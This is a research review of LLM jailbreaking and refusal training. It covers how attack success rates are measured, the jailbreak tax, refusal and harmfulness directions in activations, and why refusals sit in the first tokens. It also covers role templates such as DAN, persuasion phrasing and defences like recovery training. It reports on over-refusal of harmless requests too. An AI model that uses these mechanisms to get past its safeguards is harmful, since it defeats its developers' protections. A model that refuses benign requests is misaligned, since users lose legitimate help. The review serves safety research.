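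Methods that prevent more refusals probably do tend to lower answer quality, but the way the researchers measured refusal may exaggerate this pattern. They used phrase matching, which counts gibberish as compliance, so a method that turns the model's output into nonsense would appear very good at preventing refusals and very bad for quality. A few methods were exceptions and got detailed answers from safety-tuned models.

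*The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun et al., 2025) measured the loss of quality more exactly. Judging a real answer about weapons takes expertise that the annotators and the judge model may lack, so the researchers used questions with known answers, mostly school maths problems and multiple-choice questions about biology. They made some models refuse these questions by adding an instruction to refuse the subject, and others by fine-tuning. They then applied eight jailbreak methods and marked the answers.

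The jailbreak tax is the share of the model's original accuracy that is lost:

$$\text{tax} = \frac{A_{\text{base}} - A_{\text{jail}}}{A_{\text{base}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{base}}$ is the model's accuracy before the researchers made it refuse, and $A_{\text{jail}}$ is its accuracy on the questions it answered after the jailbreak. Leaving out the questions it still refused keeps answer quality separate from the success rate.

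Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9% of the school maths problems. Under the most damaging method, the tax was 91%, so the model solved only about 8% of the problems it answered. The highest tax in the study was 92%, also on maths. Other methods had almost no tax, and a method's success rate did not predict its tax.

Refusal does not seem to have caused the loss. When the researchers overrode the instruction to refuse, the model answered as well as before. The loss must have come from how the jailbreak prompts changed the question, or from the extra work they gave the model.

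One part of the study relied on a model's existing refusal training, using maths problems reworded to involve crimes or weapons. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused most of them. Jailbreak prompts got it to answer, in some cases more than 99% of the time, but its accuracy was up to 26% lower than on problems reworded to involve things like unicorns. Since those problems were odd too, odd subject matter alone can't explain the drop.

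Huang and colleagues reasonably object that maths and biology questions may not represent real malicious requests. A single slip makes a maths answer wrong, but an abusive message can contain many errors and still be abusive. The tax therefore probably matters little for hate speech. It should matter more for technical instructions, where mistakes add up, but a school maths test doesn't directly measure how large the loss would be there.

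More recent results suggest that defenders should not count on the tax. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using harder scientific questions with a focus on biology. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, but Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when allowed to reason at length. Losses were generally larger on reasoning-heavy tasks than on those that mostly required recall.

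Nikolić and colleagues had found no such reduction in losses when they compared Llama models of three sizes. The results may differ because Zhu and colleagues used much stronger models and took most of their jailbreaks from experienced testers. It could also matter that they tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker might. But they used harmless questions with known answers, so Huang and colleagues' objection applies to the small losses as much as to the large ones.

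### When two rates can be compared

Papers on jailbreak prompts regularly compare success rates to argue that one method is stronger or one model safer. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many of these comparisons don't support the conclusions drawn from them. They say the rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare (conceptual coherence), and each rate must measure its quantity accurately (measurement validity).

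Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of incoherence is a paper that reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for an older one. The paper sampled 392 responses to each request with the new method and selected the most promising one, but sampled only one response with the older method. By the budget formula, even a 1% chance of success per response gives a 98% chance of at least one success in 392. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a drug trial that measures survival after two years for the new treatment and after three years for the old one. The new method may still be better, but we can't tell from those two rates.

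One study suggests giving the plain request as many tries as the jailbreak. It sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B and drew 50 responses to each with the randomness turned up, and 83% of the requests succeeded. An earlier study had tested 17 jailbreak methods on the same model, allowing about 50 tries. Its best method reached 88%, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is only approximate, but much of the jailbreaks' apparent effectiveness may have come from the number of tries.

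Equal budgets are not enough if the judge makes different mistakes on different models. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, $\text{TPR}$ the share of real successes that the judge catches, and $\text{FPR}$ the share of failures that it wrongly flags. With one response per request, the expected reported rate is

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1 - \alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two models that both have a true success rate of 50%, and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. For one model, the judge catches 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures, so the reported rate is 46%. For the other, the figures are 90% and 30%, so the reported rate is 60%. The second model looks clearly less safe, although only the judge's errors differ. To show that this can happen in practice, they cite a study in which two judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's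 safe responses for a harmful one, an error they rarely made with other models.

The test requests can also make reported rates unreliable. Souly and colleagues found that 24 of the 520 requests in AdvBench ask for instructions for making a bomb, so a method that works on that subject gets credit many times. Other collections contain questions that nobody could answer from the information given, or that models answer without a jailbreak.

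The 160 requests in Chouldechova and colleagues' check have this last problem. They came from the earlier study of 17 methods, in which between 31% and 52% of them succeeded at the first attempt with no jailbreak. Some of the supposedly harmful requests were for things like tips on using adult dating apps. That study also reported success rates above 80% for political requests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban on political uses. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten political requests and judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one, while seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. A model that answers most of these requests may be doing what its developer intended, so a high success rate on them is poor evidence that a jailbreak prompt overcame any safeguard.

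## How does refusal training work, and where does it leave gaps?

### What the loss does to a refusal

For pairs of harmful requests and safe replies, the training loss is a sum of penalties, one for each token of the reply. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024), a study of how models learn to refuse, writes it as

$$L = -\mathbb{E}\,\log P(r \mid q) = -\mathbb{E}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(r_i \mid q, r_{<i})$$

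Here $q$ is the request, $r$ is the safe reply, $r_i$ is its $i$-th token, $r_{<i}$ is the part of the reply before that token, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training pairs. If the model gives "Sorry" a probability of 1% where the example reply has that word, the penalty is 4.6, and at 99% it is about 0.01. Reducing the total penalty makes refusals more likely. It also makes other openings less likely, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1.

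The effect on a reworded request is easier to see in log-odds. If $p$ is the probability that the model refuses, the log-odds of refusal are

$$z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Log-odds of 0 mean an even chance of refusal. Suppose training has set the log-odds at 6 for some request, which is a 99.8% chance of refusal, and a new prompt lowers them by 2. The chance of refusal falls to 98.2%. The same drop would take a request with log-odds of 1 from a 73% chance of refusal to 27%. These numbers are invented, but they show how rewording a prompt can lower the log-odds of refusal yet barely change how often the model refuses.

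The chance of compliance in the first case has still risen about sevenfold, from 0.25% to 1.8%, which repeated sampling might reveal.

The training loss also has less effect as refusal becomes more likely. If the model can only refuse or comply, the slope of the loss with respect to the log-odds of refusal, $z$, is $-(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of refusal. The slope's magnitude is 0.5 at even odds but only 0.0025 at $z = 6$. Once the model reliably refuses the training requests, further training on them does little to strengthen its refusals.

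### Refusal and harmfulness inside the model

A model turns each token of text into a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates the list layer by layer. Researchers can treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions and look for directions that correspond to a concept or behaviour.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for one that corresponds to refusal. They ran harmful and harmless instructions through 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters (another word for weights). For each model, they took the difference between the average activations:

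$$d = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

When the researchers added $d$ to a model's activations during harmless requests, the model refused those too. One model, asked about the health benefits of yoga, replied that yoga could be dangerous. The models' refusals of harmful requests also depended on this direction, so the researchers concluded that it was both necessary and sufficient for refusal.

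Later work has complicated that account. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, notes that the first evidence came from English. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found cones of up to five dimensions whose directions control refusal in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 sets of prompts that models might decline, including dangerous requests, requests beyond the model's abilities and questions with missing information. Each set gave a different direction in the model's activations. The typical cosine similarity between two directions was 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones. Yet pushing the activations along any of the 11 had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused. The choice of direction mainly changed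 the style of the refusal, such as citing a policy or asking for more details.

So the single direction oversimplified what the model represents, but it described changes in the model's behaviour reasonably well. This gives some support to treating refusal as one number, as the log-odds example does. In these experiments, raising that number made the models refuse more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones.

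Another revision, which matters more for prompting, separates harmfulness from refusal. Arditi and colleagues had compared harmful requests with harmless ones, but the models refused nearly all the harmful requests and answered the harmless ones, so the difference in activations could reflect either harm or refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished the two by using harmful requests that models had answered and harmless ones that they had refused. At the last token of the user's request, the activations clustered by whether the request was harmful. At the last token of the full prompt, a few formatting tokens later, they clustered by whether the model would refuse.

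To check that the two directions do different things, Zhao and colleagues took harmless requests and added a question asking whether the request could cause harm. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from no to yes, but pushing them along the refusal direction generally did not, even though that same push makes a model refuse harmless requests.

A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and answer it anyway. Zhao and colleagues found this with some jailbreak prompts, which weakened the refusal signal but left much of the harmfulness signal in place. They also built a detector that reads the harmfulness signal. It correctly classified 75% of persuasive jailbreak prompts that had worked against Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate moderation model.

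*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tracked the harmfulness and refusal signals into the reply, using successful jailbreak prompts from three families on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. For Llama, prompts that gave the model a persona suppressed refusal but left the harmfulness signal strong. Requests disguised as code weakened both signals. Requests rewritten to sound innocent suppressed the harmfulness signal, yet the model complied while the refusal signal was still active, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that refusal is a simple switch.

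Once the models began to write harmful answers, the harmfulness signal returned, strongly for the persona and rewritten prompts and moderately for the code. The models kept writing despite this internal signal that the answers were harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) similarly found that a model's internal safety signal grows as a harmful answer gets longer, although the signal is clear only at certain tokens, such as the marker that opens the assistant's turn.

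### Why models rarely stop halfway

In most refusal training examples, the refusal comes in the first few words, a pattern that *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* calls refusal position bias. The researchers sent 800 jailbreak prompts to Llama 3 8B Instruct and found refusal words in 480 replies. In 478 of those, the words came within the first five tokens. For the 70B model, the count was 441 out of 443.

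Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, explain why a model can get away with learning so little. The probability of a harmful reply $h$ is a product of two factors:

$$P(h \mid q) = P(h_1 \mid q)\; P(h_{>1} \mid q, h_1)$$

The probability of a harmful reply is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. If training cuts the first probability to one in a thousand, the harmful reply becomes very unlikely even if the second has not changed.

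Qi and colleagues tested how much the first words of a reply affect whether it is harmful, using base models, which had received no safety training. Llama 2 7B gave harmful replies to 68.6% of 330 harmful requests. When the researchers started each reply with a short apology and refusal, the rate fell to 2.1%. For Gemma 7B, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Both models had already learned in pretraining how a refusal continues, so safety training would only need to teach them to start one.

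The safety-tuned version of Llama 2 7B almost never gave a harmful reply when it wrote the answer from the beginning. But when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully 42.1% of the time, and when given 40 tokens, 57.0%.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the training loss. The loss pushes on each token less as its probability rises, just as it does with the log-odds of refusal. After an opening such as "I cannot", a base model already predicts the rest of a refusal fairly well, so training on the later tokens changes it little. The formal proof describes an idealised case in which these later probabilities are close to 1. When the researchers measured them in two Llama models, the probabilities rose sharply after the first few tokens, but to levels nearer 0.5.

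Qi and colleagues point to the data as well. People who write example replies have no natural reason to start helping with a crime and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never reaches the middle of a harmful answer, so it almost never receives a penalty for continuing one.

This concentration makes refusals both hard to shift and brittle. To work, a new role or a politer request has to change the first few tokens, where safety training had most of its effect. If a prompt does change them, safety training does much less to prevent the rest of the answer.

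### Training a model to stop later

The remedy in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* is to train on replies that go wrong and then recover. Its loss on the safety data has two parts:

$$L = -\mathbb{E}\,\log P(r \mid q, h_{<k}) \;-\; \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{|h|} \log P(\text{sorry} \mid q, h_{<t})$$

In the first part of the training, the model is given the opening of a harmful reply, cut off at a random point, and learns to continue with a safe reply. The second part trains the model to make "sorry" more likely at every position in the harmful reply. Neither part trains it to produce the harmful text.

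The researchers trained a Llama 3 70B base model themselves and tested this on it with six kinds of attack. People judged the replies. The last column shows how often the model refused harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python program.

| Training | Average attack success | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Standard safety examples | 70.6% | 18.8% |
| With the remedy | 8.8% | 64.0% |
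| With the remedy and 200 borderline examples | 13.2% | 18.0% |

The remedy hardly changed the model's scores on maths, knowledge and general helpfulness, but without added examples of harmless borderline questions, it made the model refuse almost two-thirds of such questions. The 200 added examples came from the same collection as the test questions, so the result may overstate how well they work and doesn't show how the model would treat other kinds of borderline questions.

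Most of the gain came from the second part of the loss. On the four kinds of attack that needed no access to the model's internals, the first part alone reduced the average success rate only from 63.6% to 55.8%, evidently because it gave the model just one chance to recover per example. The second part alone reduced the rate to 17.6%, and both together reduced it to 11.8%.

Qi and colleagues had some success with a simpler version, which added 256 recovery examples to the training of Llama 2 7B. When the reply already began with 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful continuations fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. Newer methods also affect tokens further into the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains in stages and measures how much less likely each token of an unsafe reply becomes. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the average reduction in log-probability rose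 from 3.3 to 9.0, so a typical unsafe token went from about 27 times less likely than in the unaligned model to about 8,000 times.

Chua and colleagues trained models so that the harmfulness and refusal signals rise together in both the prompt and the reply. Average attack success fell by a factor of 4.67 on Llama 3.1 8B and 4.75 on Qwen 2.5 7B, and the models refused fewer harmless requests than before. The tests covered only four jailbreak methods, but the result suggests that training can partly supply the missing link between recognising harm and refusing.

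### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Some prompts don't trigger a refusal at the start of the reply, and the position of refusals within replies doesn't explain why. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two explanations that researchers still use.

The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, to follow instructions and to be safe, and these aims sometimes conflict. A jailbreak prompt can attach harmless-looking instructions to a harmful request so that refusing would break the instructions or be an unlikely continuation of the text. In one test on GPT-4, Wei and colleagues reversed the instructions in such a prompt, and the prompt then failed on every request, so the content of the instructions must have mattered, not just the presence of extra text.

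The second is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. A model may learn from the web to follow instructions written in an unusual encoding, although none of its safety examples used that encoding. It can then carry out requests in that encoding without having learned to refuse them.

A prompt that exploits competing objectives lowers the log-odds of refusal, which training had raised. Mismatched generalisation involves inputs for which training never raised those odds much. An ordinary template makes little use of either weakness, because it usually states a familiar kind of request in plain language, and an instruction to play a role or be more specific need not conflict with refusing.

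Wei and colleagues used the two ideas to design new prompts for GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, the leading models at the time. The prompts worked on more than 96% of the requests tested, including all 32 taken or adapted from the companies' own safety tests. The researchers counted any on-topic answer as a success, whatever its quality, so the rate would probably be lower under a stricter standard. Still, using the ideas to build new prompts that work is stronger evidence for them than using them to explain old prompts.

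Safety training can also make models refuse harmless requests. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split the replies in a safety dataset into a stock refusal ("I'm sorry, but...") and the reasons that follow. They trained models on both parts together and on each part alone. A model trained on both parts refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. In one test of harmless but dangerous-sounding questions, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 39% when trained on both parts and 71% when trained on the reasons alone.

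Kim and Kim conclude that stock phrases teach models to react to surface cues. But there was little sign that reducing this reliance on cues made models better at resisting jailbreak prompts. Across four sets of harmful and jailbreak-style requests, the Llama model complied 20% of the time when trained on reasons alone and 21% when trained on both reasons and stock phrases. Reducing needless refusals and closing the gaps that jailbreak prompts use are at least partly separate problems.

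### Are the model's representations to blame?

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) argue that jailbreaks stem from the way models represent text in context, not just from safety training that fails to generalise. Their evidence is that the same jailbreak prompts often work on different models.

Researchers applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests and collected ten responses to each resulting prompt from 20 open models. They also measured how similarly each pair of models represented 10,000 harmless prompts, by checking whether both models placed the same prompts close together. The more similar two models were, the better a prompt's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No pair of very similar models had low transfer, though some dissimilar pairs had high transfer.

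That pattern alone might arise simply because similar models often come from the same developer and may have had much the same safety training, with the same gaps. To test this, Angell and colleagues trained a "student" model on a "teacher" model's answers to harmless instructions, along with some of the student's own refusals. In one pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs tested, prompts that worked well on the student became more likely to work on the teacher. The student had seen none of the teacher's refusals, so shared safety examples can't account for the change.

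The experiment is good evidence that representations matter, but it doesn't refute Wei and colleagues. Angell and colleagues themselves write that jailbreaks are "not merely" a failure to generalise. Safety training has to work through the model's representations, so if the model represents an encoded request very differently from the requests it learned to refuse, "mismatched generalisation" and "flawed representation" may describe the same failure.

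The measurements by Chua and colleagues suggest that refusal fails in different ways for different prompts. With persona prompts, the model still represented the request as harmful, but this did not lead to a refusal, which looks more like competing objectives. With code, the harmfulness signal was weak from the start, which fits either mismatched generalisation or a representational flaw.

Researchers disagree about what to do next. Angell and colleagues argue that safeguards trained into the weights will remain vulnerable, and recommend classifiers outside the model. But Chua and colleagues used training to change the representations in two models, which made the models considerably harder to jailbreak. Their result shows that training can reduce at least some of these flaws, though not that it can solve the problem.

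### What newer training adds

Training a model to reason about written rules, as in OpenAI's deliberative alignment, in principle addresses both causes of jailbreaks that Wei and colleagues proposed. A rule can set which aim takes priority when two conflict. It can also cover requests in forms absent from the training examples, if the model understands the request and applies the rule.

Reasoning also changes where the decision happens. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess the conversation and commit to a decision before it replies. In ordinary safety-tuned models, most of the difference from the unaligned model appears in the first few tokens of the answer. In this model, the difference was spread across the assessment and peaked near the decision. When the researchers overwrote the decision, the reply became safer or less safe to match, so the decision did influence the reply.

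A model that misjudges a request can therefore still give a harmful reply. It has to judge the request before writing the answer, but Chua and colleagues found that with some prompts the harm becomes apparent only once the answer is under way. The model also can't determine who is asking through reasoning, so a rule that depends on the user's purpose may be hard to apply.

Safe completions, OpenAI's method of training models to give partial answers, avoids some of that difficulty by judging the output instead of the user's intent. Evidence that harm is sometimes easier to recognise in an answer than in a request supports this approach. However, the model now has to judge how much detail is too much, which may take expert knowledge. Several acceptable answers could also be harmful when combined.

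Safety training can start even earlier, with safety data in pretraining. Maini and colleagues reported that this reduced attack success from 38.8% to 8.4%. But both their model and the one they compared it with had also had ordinary safety training, and both had attack success rates near zero straight afterwards. The gap opened only when the researchers trained both models further on harmless maths problems, which removed much of the comparison model's safety behaviour. The figures therefore measure how well refusals survive further training, and are weak evidence of how well they withstand a clever prompt.

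The base models show the effect of pretraining more directly. Before any safety tuning, the standard model completed 44% of the harmful prompts, while the model pretrained with safety data completed 11%.

Maini and colleagues also added their measures one at a time and tested each version after the maths training:

| Pretraining data | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
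| With harmful text rewritten to explain the danger | 33.6% |
| With refusal conversations added | 25.1% |
| With moral education texts added | 20.0% |

Training on only the safest text made things worse. The researchers think a model never trained on harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it. The rate fell the rest of the way, to about 8%, when tags marked harmful passages during pretraining. Adding the tags only during later fine-tuning left the rate at about 30%.

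These models had 1.7 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to much larger ones. It is also unclear how much the method increases needless refusals, since Maini and colleagues mention a modest increase in their introduction but report none in their results. A developer can't add this protection to a finished model without repeating at least part of its pretraining. Even with the protection, about one harmful request in twelve still succeeded after the maths training in the best case.

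## Why do assigned roles and careful wording often fail?

A reworded prompt must make a refusal less likely while still telling the model what to write. Someone who wants text that demeans a particular group must convey, in some form, that the text should demean that group. A new role or a politer tone leaves that request in the prompt, where it can still trigger a refusal. If the writer replaces it with a request for, say, a frank opinion about the group, the model is more likely to answer but less likely to write abuse. Something similar happened when Zhang and colleagues gave models fictional characters to play. Refusals fell sharply, but few of the answers were hateful.

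Kim and Kim have a notation that helps here. They treat a prompt $x$ as carrying two signals:

$$\phi(x) = \phi_{\text{sem}}(x) + \phi_{\text{surf}}(x)$$

The first term stands for what the user wants, and the second for surface features such as alarming words. Kim and Kim offer this as a way of thinking about prompts and don't claim that a network separates the two. Careful rewording changes the second term. If the refusal depended mostly on the first, the writer can avoid it only by asking for something else. Wei and colleagues described the main exceptions, in which a prompt keeps the content but puts it in a form that safety training did not cover, or includes an instruction that conflicts with refusing.

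### Requests that no rewording makes harmless

For the AI Security Leaderboard, Timm and colleagues needed requests that would stay harmful however a user phrased them. A language model drafted candidates about weapons and cyberattacks, then revised them up to three times to remove filler, stated intentions and any suggestion of a legitimate use. Two specialists judged whether each remaining request made technical sense, whether it was more harmful than ordinary questions in the field, and whether someone could make it sound benign without changing its substance. The researchers rewrote requests that failed any check. The harm in the final 180 requests lies in the technical details, so a user who claims to be a researcher still has to ask for the same details.

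Other requests are harmful only because of a stated purpose. Timm and colleagues give the example of someone who asks how to get a gun in order to shoot a crowd. Without the purpose, the question is just how to get a gun, which has lawful answers. They kept such requests out of the set because simple rewording makes them legitimate. A model that answers the reworded question hasn't obviously failed, even if the person asking still has the same plan.

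A second set of 180 requests made the harmful purpose plain. The researchers sent both sets to four commercial models without any jailbreak, ten times per request, and counted a request as answered if any of the ten replies satisfied their judges. Claude Fable 5 answered none of the 360, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered one each, and Grok 4.5 answered 15. All 17 successes came from the technical set. Leaving the purpose unstated may have helped a little, although the sets also differ in how detailed the requests are.

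The plainer wording seldom seems to have hidden the harm from the models. When the researchers asked the same models to classify the requests without answering them, all but one of the 1,440 ratings were "harmful", counting blocked or refused ratings as harmful. Grok therefore also marked as harmful, or declined to rate, at least 14 of the 15 requests it answered. This fits the earlier evidence that a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply.

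Not all of these failures came from refusal training. Anthropic's service blocked every plain request to Claude Fable 5 before the model wrote anything, so its result of zero is little evidence of how the model itself would have responded. The specialists also disagreed more about chemistry and explosives, where dangerous procedures overlap with industrial and teaching uses. In those fields, a legitimate-sounding version may preserve more of the original request.

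Automatic rewriting can lose the original request. Huang and colleagues re-ran 11 published jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and scored the replies with a compact version of their JailMeter judge. Some methods, typically those that restate a request, split it up or revise it repeatedly, did far worse than their original papers had reported. Huang and colleagues attribute this to semantic drift, where the rewritten prompt no longer asks for quite the same thing. The model answers without refusing, but the answer doesn't meet the original request. A judge that checks only for refusals would count it as a success.

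Drift may not explain the whole drop. Huang and colleagues generated the prompts with Llama 2 7B or GPT-4o mini and then used them on all the models, and a prompt tuned to one model can be less effective on another. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a shared set of tests, also reports failing to reproduce some published rates and points to differences in how studies define success. It also replaces prompts that were invalid or incomplete after rewriting.

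### Why public role templates stop working

In 2023, ChatGPT users shared many role templates online. The best known, DAN ("Do Anything Now"), told the model to act as an AI without restrictions, and it went through many versions. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023) compared them and found that the older versions did worse, while the latest succeeded in all 200 attempts. The researchers attributed this to OpenAI noticing the older patterns and starting to block them, but the later versions may also just have been better written.

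*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) reconstructs the turnover in jailbreak prompts from votes on Jailbreak Chat, a website that collected them. In its model of which prompts users were likely to pick, one prompt after another became dominant during the year. Votes measure use only indirectly, but this pattern is roughly what one would expect if people kept replacing prompts that had stopped working.

*Do Anything Now* (2023) provides more direct evidence because it tested the same prompts on three dated versions of GPT-3.5. Researchers took 55 public jailbreak prompts from the 11 largest groups they had found and combined each with 390 questions on subjects that OpenAI's policy restricted. They asked every question five times and counted a reply as a success only if it answered the question.

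| GPT-3.5 version | Question alone | Average jailbreak prompt | Best jailbreak prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The values in the first column are high because many of the questions were about topics like financial advice or political campaigning, which the model often answered without a jailbreak prompt. These values barely changed, so the November version had not become stricter about the questions themselves. But with the average jailbreak prompt, a question was now about a quarter as likely to get an answer as it was alone.

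The researchers then put harmless questions, such as the sum of 1 and 1, into the prompts that had stopped working. The model refused those too, so the template itself was evidently triggering the refusals. The researchers suspect that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard. Their test doesn't show whether it was in the weights or in a filter around the model.

The safeguard, whatever it was, depended partly on exact wording. Rewording the templates automatically raised the average success rate from 10.3% to between 27% and 39%, depending on the method, but the average template still did slightly worse than no template. The researchers separately tested 129 less popular prompts, and three succeeded more than 80% of the time despite the safeguard, perhaps because OpenAI had not come across them.

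Attacks can suddenly become less effective when a model is updated. *JailbreakRadar* (2024) describes a test that repeated the same attacks every two weeks. After an update to GPT-3.5 in February 2024, all but one of them became less effective. GPT-4 was steadier over the same period, with only minor declines for two attacks.

Developers also routinely test new models against known jailbreaks, so reusing a prompt from those tests is unlikely to work. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) lists jailbreak prompts found in ChatGPT traffic, publicly known ones and others from human testers. The o1 models resisted them significantly better than GPT-4o did. In the *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025), OpenAI reports that those two models did about as well as o1.

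Most other retests had similar results. Huang and colleagues found that success rates generally fell on newer models, most clearly within the same family. When Becker and colleagues repeated HateBench, GPT-4 no longer produced any hate speech. But newer models are not always more resistant. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), the newest Claude model tested was the least robust against the types of prompt used on all the models, although fixed templates were the weakest of the study's four types.

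A patch for a specific template may not cover the technique behind it. Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of public prompts to do poorly because companies patch them, so they wrote and tested new versions of the same techniques. They recommend training models more generally, so that a user's message cannot redefine the model's role or authorise restricted content. Unlike a list of known prompts, this training could work on templates that nobody has published yet.

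### Techniques that add nothing

Jailbreak prompts often combine several techniques, and it is tempting to assume that each one helps. Timm and colleagues could check this because they had built 1,000 prompts by combining techniques at random. For each technique, they calculated the marginal lift:

$$\text{lift} = (\text{success rate with it}) - (\text{success rate without it})$$

Because the selection was random, prompts with and without a given technique should be otherwise similar, so the difference estimates what the technique adds on average.

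Several common techniques had a negligible effect or made success less likely, including five that an experienced tester had left out of a separate, hand-built set of prompts. Other techniques helped, though some only on certain subjects or on one of the two most vulnerable models. A technique with an average effect near zero could also help in some combinations and hurt in others.

A technique can fail probably because extra material makes the task harder to follow, though the lifts don't show the cause. Timm and colleagues allowed at most one transformation of the text or its format per prompt, because stacking several tends to produce prompts that models can't parse. Extra techniques may also make a prompt look more like the jailbreaks that developers have trained against.

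A role can also get in the way of the task, making a model refuse a request it would otherwise answer. In *Do Anything Now*, GPT-3.5 gave a detailed answer to a plain request for political campaign emails, but declined when a template had assigned it a character with a different sole purpose. Averages for PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, show the same effect. It answered 98.7% of plain questions about political lobbying, but only 72.3% when they were placed in a jailbreak prompt. The prompts did help with questions about illegal activity, which PaLM 2 usually refused, raising the answer rate from 12.7% to 49.3%.

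Longer prompts were not reliably better either. Across the 55 prompts, length correlated only weakly with success on GPT-3.5 (rank correlation 0.156), and the correlation was not statistically significant.

### Refusals that depend on wording

Models sometimes refuse a harmless request because it contains an alarming word. One of Kim and Kim's examples is "Where can I shoot a good photo?" A model that refuses this question is probably reacting to "shoot", and replacing the word with "take" removes the trigger without changing the question. Rewording therefore works well for innocent users, whose requests contain nothing else that should set off a refusal. It helps much less when the request is harmful however it is worded.

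The form of the example replies in safety training affects how strongly models react to such words. Earlier results from Kim and Kim showed that removing stock refusals from the examples reduced needless refusals. Moving the stock refusal from the start of each example reply to the end also helped. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's compliance with one set of harmless but dangerous-sounding questions from 39% to 60%, while its compliance with two sets of harmful requests stayed between 2% and 4%.

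The reasons given in the example replies also mattered. In a version without stock refusals, some replies named the dangerous act and others referred vaguely to "such a request". The model complied with 80% of the harmless questions after training on specific reasons, compared with 66% after vague ones. Specific reasons presumably make it easier to connect the refusal with the act rather than with incidental words in the prompt. They also slightly increased compliance with harmful requests, which was 4% to 5%, compared with 2% to 3% for the vague version.

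However, example refusals may not be the root of the problem. Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses*, trained models without them, using harmful replies and penalising the model for producing anything similar. They conclude that safe replies to toxic prompts in the training data are not the reason for over-refusal. Both results can be true if stock refusals worsen a tendency that also has other causes.

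Although models over-refuse, they respond to more than alarming words. The technical requests on the AI Security Leaderboard did not state any harmful intent, and the models still almost never answered them.

### Does persuasive phrasing work?

The best evidence that wording can change a model's answer comes from controlled studies of persuasion. In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested seven principles from co-author Robert Cialdini, a psychologist: authority, commitment, liking, reciprocity, scarcity, social proof and unity. For each principle, they wrote a prompt that used it and a control prompt that made the same request without it. The authority prompt attributed a recommendation to a famous AI developer, while its control attributed the recommendation to someone who knew nothing about AI.

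Across 28,000 conversations, GPT-4o mini complied with 33.3% of the control prompts and 72.0% of the persuasive ones. Each pair of prompts contained the same request, so the difference must come from the phrasing.

For one of the requests, compliance with the control prompts ranged from 2% to 90% depending on which principle they were paired with, even though all of them asked for the same thing and none was meant to persuade. Incidental differences between prompts, such as telling the model that the user was fine with the request, may have mattered as much as the principles did. Ranking the principles from these results is therefore risky, and Meincke and colleagues caution that the percentages depend on how they worded each principle.

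Meincke and colleagues tested two mild requests. They asked the model to call the user a jerk, which does no obvious harm to someone who has asked for it, and they asked how to synthesise lidocaine, a common local anaesthetic. A developer has much less reason to train firm refusals for these requests than for questions about making nerve agents.

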